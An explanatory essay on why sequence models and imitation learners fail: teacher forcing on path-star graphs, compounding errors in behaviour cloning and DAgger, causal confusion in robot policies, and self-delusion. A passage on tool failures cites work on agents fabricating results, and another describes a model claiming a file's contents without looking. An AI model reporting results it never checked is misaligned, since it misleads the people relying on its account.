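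A model can still use the Clever Hans cheat when the goal or the arm length varies, because the answer still reveals each previous node. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs training on smaller versions of the same problem, and that preventing the cheat isn't necessary. This is compatible with the account of lost supervision, because the later nodes could have provided those smaller problems, and other examples can provide them if the cheat prevents that. But Frydenlund's conclusion weakens the broader suggestion that next-token training cannot teach a model to plan.

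Frydenlund also questions whether the difficulty has much to do with planning. Some models had to begin by matching the first node of each arm with its last, which requires following each arm through the shuffled list but not choosing between arms. They learned to identify the first and last nodes but usually couldn't pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. None of Frydenlund's remedies kept working as the graphs grew, so the underlying difficulty remains unexplained.

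Exponential search is not a complete explanation either. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that a simplified two-layer transformer failed under next-token training even on three-node paths, where the first node is one step back from the goal.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result. The team, which includes an author of the original paper, trained a transformer to memorise the connections in one enormous path-star graph, and also trained it on the full paths to some of the end nodes. The model then found paths to the other end nodes, although it had seen those paths only as separate connections and had not been taught the intermediate steps.

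The network's internal representations of the nodes reflected how far apart they were in the graph, even for nodes that had never appeared together. It could therefore choose the first node roughly by moving towards the goal. If it had stored the connections as a plain lookup table, it should have failed according to the exponential argument. A model can't learn these distances in advance for the original task, where each prompt contains a new graph with new labels. Still, the result means that a problem with many steps and a single hard target can be learnable, depending on how the network represents it.

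### Predicting further ahead

Instead of hiding the answer, a trainer can keep teacher forcing and require the model to predict more than the next token. In multi-token prediction, the network has $k$ outputs, and training maximises

$$\sum_t \sum_{m=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta,m}(y^*_{t+m} \mid x, y^*_{\le t}).$$

Here $p_{\theta,m}$ is the output that predicts $m$ tokens ahead. The model writes its answers with the first output, $m=1$, and the others only shape the network during training.

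Suppose a path runs from the start through $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the goal. With $k = 2$, the model must predict $b$ when it has received only the start, and $c$ when it has received the path only as far as $a$. The node $c$ is one step back from the goal, $b$ is two and $a$ is three. The extra targets may therefore provide the series of smaller problems that Frydenlund considers necessary, although a model could also reach $c$ with two forward lookups from $a$.

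Huang and colleagues found that predicting one extra token could be enough. On graphs with two arms and five nodes per path, training with the extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% whatever the amount of data. They also proved how this happens for a simplified transformer and three-node paths. The extra output directly trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the node that points to it. In next-token training, a single target has to train both layers at once.

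Huang and colleagues also tested trees where the path branches at every node, so that a single lookup never gives the next node. Next-token training began to work there and improved with more data and larger models, which supports the claim that the cheat does harm. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so preventing the cheat can't be its only advantage. Multi-token prediction also raised accuracy from 10.4% to as much as 87.5% on a logic puzzle that asks for true and false values that satisfy a formula.

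Predicting exact tokens several places ahead is difficult. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, added an easier objective to next-token training, in which the model ranks tokens by how soon they will appear. Their accuracies on path-star graphs, in percent, were:

| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
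| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and order of later ones | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model trained to predict two tokens did much worse here than the one in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where there were only two arms to choose between. Ranking may do better because the model gets credit for favouring nodes on the correct arm before it can place them exactly. A ranking objective was also among the more successful methods Frydenlund tried in 2025.

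Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Since each state helps determine later outputs, this training pushes early states to contain information about the rest of the path. The method scored close to 100% on all three graph shapes they tested, the largest with seven arms and seven nodes per path. Multi-token prediction and two other methods designed to make a model encode more of the future did not consistently score that high.

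Those two methods had done better in their developers' own experiments, but on an easier version of the task, with 50 node labels and new graphs for every training step. Teoh and colleagues kept to the original 100 labels and 200,000 graphs. New graphs prevent memorising and provide far more examples. Frydenlund found that ordinary next-token training still fails with them, but whether another method appears to work can depend on them. Frydenlund's method of varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when the dataset was fixed and other details matched the original task. Success with new graphs at every step therefore doesn't show that a method can learn from limited data.

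Researchers can also change the training text and keep the same objective. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inserted some of the answer's later nodes just before its first node, between two special markers. The model had to predict a later node before the answer revealed the nodes leading to it. On graphs with five-node paths and two, five or 20 arms, this raised accuracy to 100%, even when the model wrote its answer without inserted nodes. On graphs with ten-node paths and two arms, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model answered directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote some later nodes itself.

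### From star graphs to language models

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same problem could arise in story writing. In one of their examples, a friend turns against the hero and is later revealed to be a double agent. The author must have planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. But a model trained on the finished story receives the betrayal and most of the explanation before it has to predict the ending. It might learn to write endings that fit earlier events without learning to plan those events with an ending in mind. It might then write arbitrary twists and have to justify them afterward. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

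The star graph was designed to give a model almost no help. Its labels have no meaning, every graph in an experiment has the same shape, and each answer contains only one difficult choice. Text from books and the web is far more varied. It includes both short and long plans, and explanations that state a goal before the steps towards it. Frydenlund's experiments showed that even a little variety can make the graph task learnable. Although the experiments used small networks and no natural language, they give good reason to doubt that large models trained on such varied text fail in the same way.

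There is also evidence that next-token training teaches models about more than single words. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites studies that found internal representations of people and places whose names span several tokens. But a model that represents a name as one unit hasn't thereby shown that it can choose the first step of a plan by working back from the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that even when researchers can read a model's future words from its internal state, the plan may be bad.

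A more direct test is to train language models with objectives that solve the star graph. So far, this has improved them only slightly. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 billion tokens of text. Training a model to predict its next internal state raised its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made it slightly worse at predicting the next token.

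Zuhri and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models trained with multi-token prediction scored lower than those trained with next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks. Models trained to predict token order scored higher than the next-token models on seven of the nine. But their largest gain, from 24.3% to 30.9%, was on trivia questions, which need little planning, and they did slightly worse than the next-token models on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

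If the Clever Hans cheat were a major obstacle in ordinary text, one might expect these objectives to have helped more. But the evidence is limited because most of the benchmarks require a short answer or a choice between given options, and a model can do well on them without planning a long output. The failure on star graphs shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning a simple procedure, but it is still unknown how often this happens when large language models are trained.

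Large models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer. On a star graph, a model could list the path backward and then copy it forward, which would turn the hard first choice into a series of easy lookups. Supervised training can teach this if the examples include these steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that reinforcement learning would lead a model to discover the backward method without such examples, because a model that can't plan may almost never produce a good plan to reward.

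On a star graph with two arms, a guess is right half the time, so that difficulty doesn't arise. But if the model writes only the path, a reward for reaching the goal depends on the same first choice as the likelihood did and gives no more information about how to make it. Reward could help if the model sometimes wrote useful intermediate steps, because training could then make those steps more likely.

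## Imitation: copying an expert's actions without the reasons for them

Behaviour cloning is teacher forcing for an agent, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. On the star graphs, a model given the correct first node almost never went wrong afterwards, but an agent in the world often goes wrong later because each action changes what it observes next.

A recording of an expert shows what the expert did but not why. A policy cloned from it can fail in two ways. It may copy the expert well in the recorded situations, then drift into others for which it has no examples. It may also predict the expert's actions from something the expert was not responding to.

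### How errors accumulate

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action at 1% of steps, independently. Its chance of getting through 200 steps without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. One error also makes further errors more likely, because the policy learned only from states that the expert visited. If an expert driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the training data never shows how to get back from the edge. After one bad turn, the policy is in a state unlike any it was trained on, where it is more likely to make another error. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls this mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's by its usual name, covariate shift. In text models trained with teacher forcing, it is called exposure bias.

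A very simple sequence shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the target alternates, 0 1 0 1 and so on, and the model predicts each symbol from the one before it, with probability $\epsilon$ of an error. Given the correct previous symbols, it makes $\epsilon T$ errors on average in a sequence of length $T$. When it runs on its own outputs, one error puts every later symbol out of step, until another error happens to put the sequence right. The chance that symbol $t$ is wrong is then $\frac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$, so the expected number of wrong symbols is

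$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an equivalent formula from a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen. It gives these numbers:

| Error rate | Length | Wrong symbols, given correct earlier ones | Wrong symbols, given its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 76 |
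| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.4 | 63 |

Doubling the length in the last two rows multiplies the errors by about three and a half. The factor approaches four as the error rate gets very small, which means the errors grow quadratically with length.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that cloning can't do worse than this kind of growth. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running a policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

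$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound holds because the policy leaves the expert's path with probability at most $T\epsilon$, and leaving it adds at most $T$ to the total cost. The cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so the bound can't be improved in general. But it describes the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from a mistake. With an error rate of 1% and 200 steps, the bound is 400, twice the largest possible cost, so it rules nothing out. It also takes $\epsilon$ as given, although how $\epsilon$ depends on the amount of data matters a great deal.

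### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner act during training and have the expert label each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The best-known version is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It starts with ordinary cloning. The trainer then runs the learned policy, adds the states it reaches and the expert's labels to the dataset, and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After repeating this cycle, the trainer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

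With enough rounds, at least one of these policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

$\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single available policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. On a wide road, the expert soon returns to the lane, so $u$ is small and the cost grows only linearly with $T$. If one mistake can send the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again. $\epsilon_N$ also differs from cloning's error rate because DAgger has to fit a wider range of states than just the expert's, which may be harder.

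Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track with no barriers. A linear controller steered from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training the controller on more laps by the human driver did not reduce falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

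Another experiment used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. More recordings didn't help here either, but the player trained with DAgger learned to free itself.

Searn had already trained on the learner's own states in 2009, but it produced a random mixture of policies from different rounds, some worse than others. DAgger produces a single policy, which travelled further in the Mario game than Searn's did at any setting Ross and colleagues tried. However, Searn scores each action by the loss it leads to, while DAgger records only which action the expert would take, so it treats a slightly worse action the same as a disastrous one. Langford and Daumé, in *Advances in Structured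 Prediction*, call this DAgger's biggest weakness. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, extended DAgger to account for these losses. In their algorithm, AggreVaTe, the learner acts up to some state and tries an action there, the expert completes the run, and the algorithm records the total loss.

Langford and Daumé compare such methods by who acts before the choice that is being scored and who acts after it:

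| Before the choice | After the choice | What follows if the learner gets every choice right by this measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Anyone | The policy may still do arbitrarily badly |
| Learner | Expert | It does as well as the expert, though changing one action might improve it |
| Learner | Expert or learner, at random | It does as well as the expert, and changing one action can't improve it |
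| Learner | Learner | The method is reinforcement learning |

Behaviour cloning takes all its training states from the expert. In reinforcement learning, the expert has no part in the run, and on-policy training of language models follows the same pattern.

### Scheduled sampling

The expert that a language model imitates is usually a fixed text, which doesn't show what should follow sentences it doesn't contain. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, tries to prepare the model for its own mistakes without that information. Before each word, the training program randomly gives the model either the correct previous word or one the model predicted. The chance of receiving the correct word falls as training goes on, so the model gradually has to continue from more of its own predictions.

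The weakness is that the target doesn't change when the model's words do. Suppose the target is "a small boat sank" and the model has written "a boat". A sensible next word is "sank", but the third word of the target is "boat", so the model learns to write "a boat boat". With DAgger, an expert would instead supply the best continuation of "a boat".

A more serious problem arises when an input has several correct outputs. Suppose half of the training answers to a question are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". Under teacher forcing, the model would learn that "York" follows "New". But if the model always receives its own first word during training, that word doesn't indicate which answer is the target. The best it can do is give "York" and "Angeles" a probability of one half each, whatever its first word was, so half its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Scheduled sampling,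 taken to its limit, therefore trains a policy to ignore its own earlier words.

The objection doesn't apply to tasks where a program can work out the best next step from any partial output. In parsing, for example, a program can find the action that leads to the fewest wrong links. Such a rule is harder to write for translation. One that maximises BLEU may select an ungrammatical continuation because it adds a common word that the sentence still lacks.

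### When cloning does not drift

Despite the quadratic bound, plain cloning is still the usual form of imitation learning, and language models trained by teacher forcing write long passages that stay coherent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) partly explains why.

A policy with an average error rate of 1% per step might make about two errors in nearly every 200-step run, or it might follow the expert exactly in 99% of runs and be wrong at every step of the rest. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first case, where any error might ruin the run it occurs in. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs in which the learner disagrees with the expert at least once. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, so this share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's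 states to the learner's without multiplying by $T$.

Training on log-likelihood makes this share small, because adding up the log-probabilities of the actions scores the recorded run as a whole. For $n$ recorded runs, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

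where $R$ is the range of the total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available to the learner. The length of the run doesn't appear. With a million policies, a total reward between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 recordings are enough to come within 0.1 of the expert, whether each run has twenty steps or twenty thousand.

The result requires an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state and a learner that can represent the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because separate policies for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. In that case, if the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed may again grow quadratically with $T$.

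Under the main conditions, no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem, even if mistakes are easy to correct, but one can still do better on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second step. A cloning method has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. The number of runs DAgger needs for this does not grow with the pattern's complexity.

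Foster and colleagues found that cloning a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider got no harder as the runs got longer. Each learner had the same network architecture as the expert it was copying, and the experts always took their most likely or average action, so the experiments met the conditions by design. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the learner got worse as the sequences grew, and the expert itself needed a more complex network.

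This helps explain why training on more laps didn't improve the kart's driving. A linear function of a few hundred pixels probably can't reproduce human steering, and the Mario player had no access to the internal state its expert used. A policy that can't match the expert's actions will keep making errors however much data it has.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation, known as misspecification. It uses the squared Hellinger distance to measure how far the learner's distribution of runs is from the expert's. If the best available policy is at distance $d$, log-likelihood training may select one at a distance of around $dT$, capped at a constant. It sometimes selects a useless policy when a good one is available.

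Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step, not just one using the logarithm, can suffer the same growth, even when it knows the expert's exact probabilities. This includes Ross and Bagnell's earliest interactive method, which trains a separate policy for each step, so consulting the expert doesn't always prevent the growth. The proof uses an example in which even the best policy differs from the expert by an exponentially small amount, so it may exaggerate how much this matters in practice. A method that compares whole sequences avoids the growth in principle but takes far too much computation. For one simple family of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

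Large language models seem likely to meet Foster and colleagues' conditions better than a linear kart controller does. But they still imitate text written by people who knew things the text doesn't contain, and a small model trained on a larger model's answers may not be able to represent the larger model.

### Predicting the action from the wrong cue

A policy can also go wrong in states that the expert visited often. Suppose a recording of a driver has ten steps per second, each labeled "go" or "stop", and the driver switches between them at 1% of steps. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right 99% of the time without using any information about the road. It is wrong only when the driver responds to something, such as a light turning green.

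The conditional mutual information that measured the added loss from ignoring an image also applies here. If the road determines the right action, the expected loss from ignoring the road and relying on the previous action is 0.056 in natural-logarithm units, the same as for the digit model that saw a pair of zeros once in a hundred examples. Training therefore favours looking at the road only weakly. A policy that relies on the previous action would have excellent accuracy on the recordings, but a car that follows it from a standstill would never move.

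Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. One of their examples is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well even though the braking causes the light. When the policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. Covering the dashboard would improve the policy, even though it removes information. Removing information doesn't fix drift, because the policy still hasn't seen the edge of the road.

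The two failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The Mario player received its own last six actions as part of its input. Ross and colleagues attribute its habit of getting stuck to the missing recordings, and this is a convincing explanation. But a policy that had learned to go on doing what it was doing would also keep pushing against an obstacle. A tester could separate the two by taking a state from the expert's own recordings and changing only the previous actions. If the policy's choice changes when the right action doesn't, it is relying on the wrong cue. (A model that treats its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew makes a related error, called self-delusion.)

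### Robots that ignore their instructions

The most thorough recent evidence of policies using the wrong cue comes from vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Developers build them from models that already handle images and text, then train them on recordings of people operating robots. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators usually repeat one task many times in the same scene. If a cabinet is in view, the instruction is nearly always to open it, so a model can predict the action from the image alone.

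To see how much the instruction matters, they trained a model without any. These are success rates in simulation, in percent:

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by choosing one of them regardless of the instruction. For SimplerEnv, the models learned from recordings of real robots but then had to work in unfamiliar-looking simulated scenes, where any visual cues they had relied on no longer helped.

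Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with the inequality

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, and a model can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, the right side is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

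As in the tests without images, success without instructions doesn't prove that a model ignores them when it has them, and the score of 97.4% on LIBERO Goal requires using them. On the real-robot recordings, the loss was also higher when the model was trained without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08). This gap suggests that the instructions carried some information even there, though Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

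Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three finished models directly. They took scenes from LIBERO in which the models had learned one task and asked for a different one that was also possible, such as handling an object that had previously been part of the background. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
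| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

These robots often completed the old task when the instruction asked for something else. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, the average success rate on the new instructions doubled, from 20% to 40%. So the models had some ability to do the new tasks but used it less when the familiar object was present. The remaining failures may well come from missing skills.

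The results for π0 also show why removing an input is an imperfect test. The model did the usual task only 18.5% of the time with no instruction, but 45% of the time when the instruction was for a different task. The first figure alone would make it look fairly dependent on language. The two figures come from different mixes of tasks, but a blank instruction is probably so unlike the training data that it disrupts the model in other ways. Changing the instruction is a better test of whether the model follows instructions.

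The same thing happened with a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup and one each with the left cup and the right cup. The arm then touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when told to take the left one and in 30% when told to take the right one.

### Which data would correct each failure

Not all remedies for drift also fix policies that use the wrong cue. Their success depends on whether the new data include cases in which the faulty policy would act differently from the expert.

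| Failure | More recordings of the same kind | An expert who labels the learner's own runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift, when the policy can represent the expert | Fix it | Fixes it, often with no advantage over recordings |
| Drift, when it can't | Help little | Usually helps, if mistakes can be undone |
| Repeating the previous action | Help slowly, if at all | Should fix it |
| Ignoring an instruction that the scene predicts | Don't fix it | Doesn't fix it |

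An interactive expert should fix a policy that repeats its last action, because the policy's own mistakes produce the missing examples. If the car waits at a green light for 30 seconds, the expert labels 300 steps in a row with "go" while the previous action is "stop". Repeating the last action is wrong on all 300 steps, whereas it was wrong on only one step in a hundred in the original recordings.

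No such examples appear when the scene predicts the instruction. An expert who watches the robot open the cabinet and corrects its grip supplies more examples of opening the cabinet, and a policy that ignores the words and relies on the image still fits them perfectly. Similarly, adding more digit pairs that summed to 3 could never expose a wrong reading. Someone has to give a different instruction in the same scene, so Lian and colleagues recommend collecting data in ambiguous scenes, where several tasks are possible.

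A few demonstrations of a competing task can help considerably. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on four real-robot tasks that competed with a well-practised one. With no demonstrations of these four tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. One demonstration of each raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. The numbers are small, and the gains were uneven. With two demonstrations of each task, the robot put the cup in the basket in 8 of 10 trials but succeeded with the right-hand cup in only 2.

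Researchers have also strengthened the instruction's effect without new demonstrations. Fang and colleagues compute the robot's action with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. When a separately trained model supplied the action without the instruction, this method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut the rate at which it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Lian and colleagues instead change the training objective to reward internal representations of the action from which the model can predict the instruction. Their model's success rate on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Both methods depend on the model having already learned something about the instruction, from its earlier training on images and text or from the few scenes where the words made a difference.

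## Acting without checking what the action did

An agent may read its instruction correctly and choose a sensible first action, but still fail because it continues as if that action had worked. Engineers call a plan open-loop if the agent chooses all its actions, $a_1, \dots, a_T$, from the first observation alone. In a closed-loop policy, the agent chooses each $a_t$ from the history $h_t$, which includes the results of earlier actions.

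An agent doesn't need to check what its actions did if it can predict their effects exactly, as a program can in the structured prediction problems that Daumé described. When actions sometimes fail, skipping the check hurts the agent's performance.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a task takes ten steps and each step succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that never checks its work completes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the agent checks each step and repeats a failed one once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$. The agent then completes all ten with probability $0.9975^{10}$, or about 97.5%.

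This assumes that the agent notices every failure, that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, whatever went wrong. To relax these assumptions, let $p$ be the chance that the first attempt works, $d$ the chance that the agent notices a failure, and $r$ the chance that the retry works. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,r.$$

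With $p = 0.95$, the results for ten steps are:

| Failures noticed | Retries that work | All ten steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 60% |
| All | 95% | 97.5% |
| All | 50% | 78% |
| Half | 95% | 77% |
| Half | 50% | 68% |

If the agent lacks permission to read a file, $r$ is zero, because the same request will fail again. It is also zero if the first attempt deleted something that the second one needs. False alarms can do harm too, since an agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one will pay twice.

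But an agent that notices a failure can do more than repeat the action. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four language models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, and made one of the tools fail. For timeouts, network errors and locked databases, a retry worked half the time, and the models reached the right answer in 55–60% of runs. They did about as well (56–59%) when a file was missing or a script crashed, although retrying never worked in those cases. Every task had another route to the answer, and the models often found it. When the operating system denied them access to a file, only 6.6% of their answers were correct.

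Checking takes extra steps, so agents often trade some of it for efficiency. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that choose a set of tools at the start and use only those. These systems are efficient, but a bad early choice can make the task fail. Systems that look for new tools throughout the task can adapt, but they need more rounds of interaction. ParaAgent runs several searches or tool calls at once and searches again if the tools turn out to be unusable.

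### The prize and the frog

An agent gains little from looking at a result if it already treats that result as certain. Imitation can make an agent wrongly certain in this way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game of two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone records which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew.

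In these recordings, every opened box contains the prize. A model that fits them perfectly will predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now suppose the model has to play the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box chosen. By Bayes' rule,

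$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \cdot \frac12}{1 \cdot \frac12 + 0 \cdot \frac12} = 1.$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The mistake lies in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert's knowledge led to the expert's choice. The model chose without that knowledge, so its choice carries no information about the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$, removes the factor and leaves the probability of each arrangement at one half:

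$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

More recordings wouldn't help, because the first calculation is correct about the expert. And if the model opens its box and finds a frog, it is in a situation the recordings never contain.

Even in a longer game, seeing results may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues tried this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is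 six times as likely to pick the best machine as any other given one. Overall, the odds double, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best even though it lost.

In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each, a model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine. A model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

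The problem disappears if the model's input includes whatever guided the expert. Once the prize's location is given, the expert's choice of box adds no information about it, and the two calculations agree. If later observations soon reveal what the expert knew, the error becomes negligible. The problem also doesn't arise if the expert was guessing, because half the recorded boxes would then contain frogs.

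Otherwise, the model needs a different kind of training. Ortega and colleagues proposed letting it act, showing it the result, and then having the expert reveal what they would have done. DAgger collects labels in much the same way. Such labels add little when the learner can copy the expert exactly, but here even a learner with unlimited capacity and data needs them. Ortega and colleagues considered training such a model from recordings alone an open problem, and argued that it would require assumptions about what the expert might have known.

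The same problem can affect language models. Someone who writes "the file has 40 rows" has usually looked at the file. If a model writes this sentence without looking, the most likely continuation is what a person who had looked would write next. This matters less when the earlier text reveals more of what that person would know. If the file's contents are already in the model's context, the model is missing little of that knowledge.

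### Asking for a good outcome

Models can make a similar mistake about luck. A method called Decision Transformer turns reinforcement learning into prediction. It trains a model on recorded runs to predict each action from the situation and the total reward, or return, that the run went on to earn. A user can then ask for a high return, and the model chooses actions that tended to come before high returns in those runs.

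Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a simple case in which this fails. There are three actions, and the recordings contain each of them equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other gamble never earns exactly 1. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model takes the losing gamble with probability

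$$P(\text{gamble} \mid R{=}1) = \frac{\frac13 \cdot \frac12}{\frac13 \cdot \frac12 + \frac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13.$$

The model's average return is then $\frac13(-2.5) + \frac23(1)$, or about −0.17, although it could have earned 1 every time. It has learned what players did in the runs that earned 1, and some of those players had gambled and won, but asking the model for the same return doesn't change the odds of the gamble.

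Paster and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a model with unlimited data and capacity. Such a model can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that a recorded run reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the actions in that run. The safe action meets this condition, but the gamble doesn't, because its chance of winning rises from one half to certainty once we know that the run earned 1. Ortega and colleagues had already raised a related objection to conditioning on goals. They argued that asking for an outcome gives the model false information about the world.

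One reply is that many standard tasks involve little luck. In most Atari games and simulated walking tasks, actions that earned a high return once will usually earn it again, and Decision Transformer does well on them. Another is to change the target the model is given, as Paster and colleagues do with their method, ESPER. It groups recorded runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond, then replaces each run's return with the average for its group. In the gambling example, each group could contain all the runs with the same action, so a request for a return of 1 would match only the safe action.

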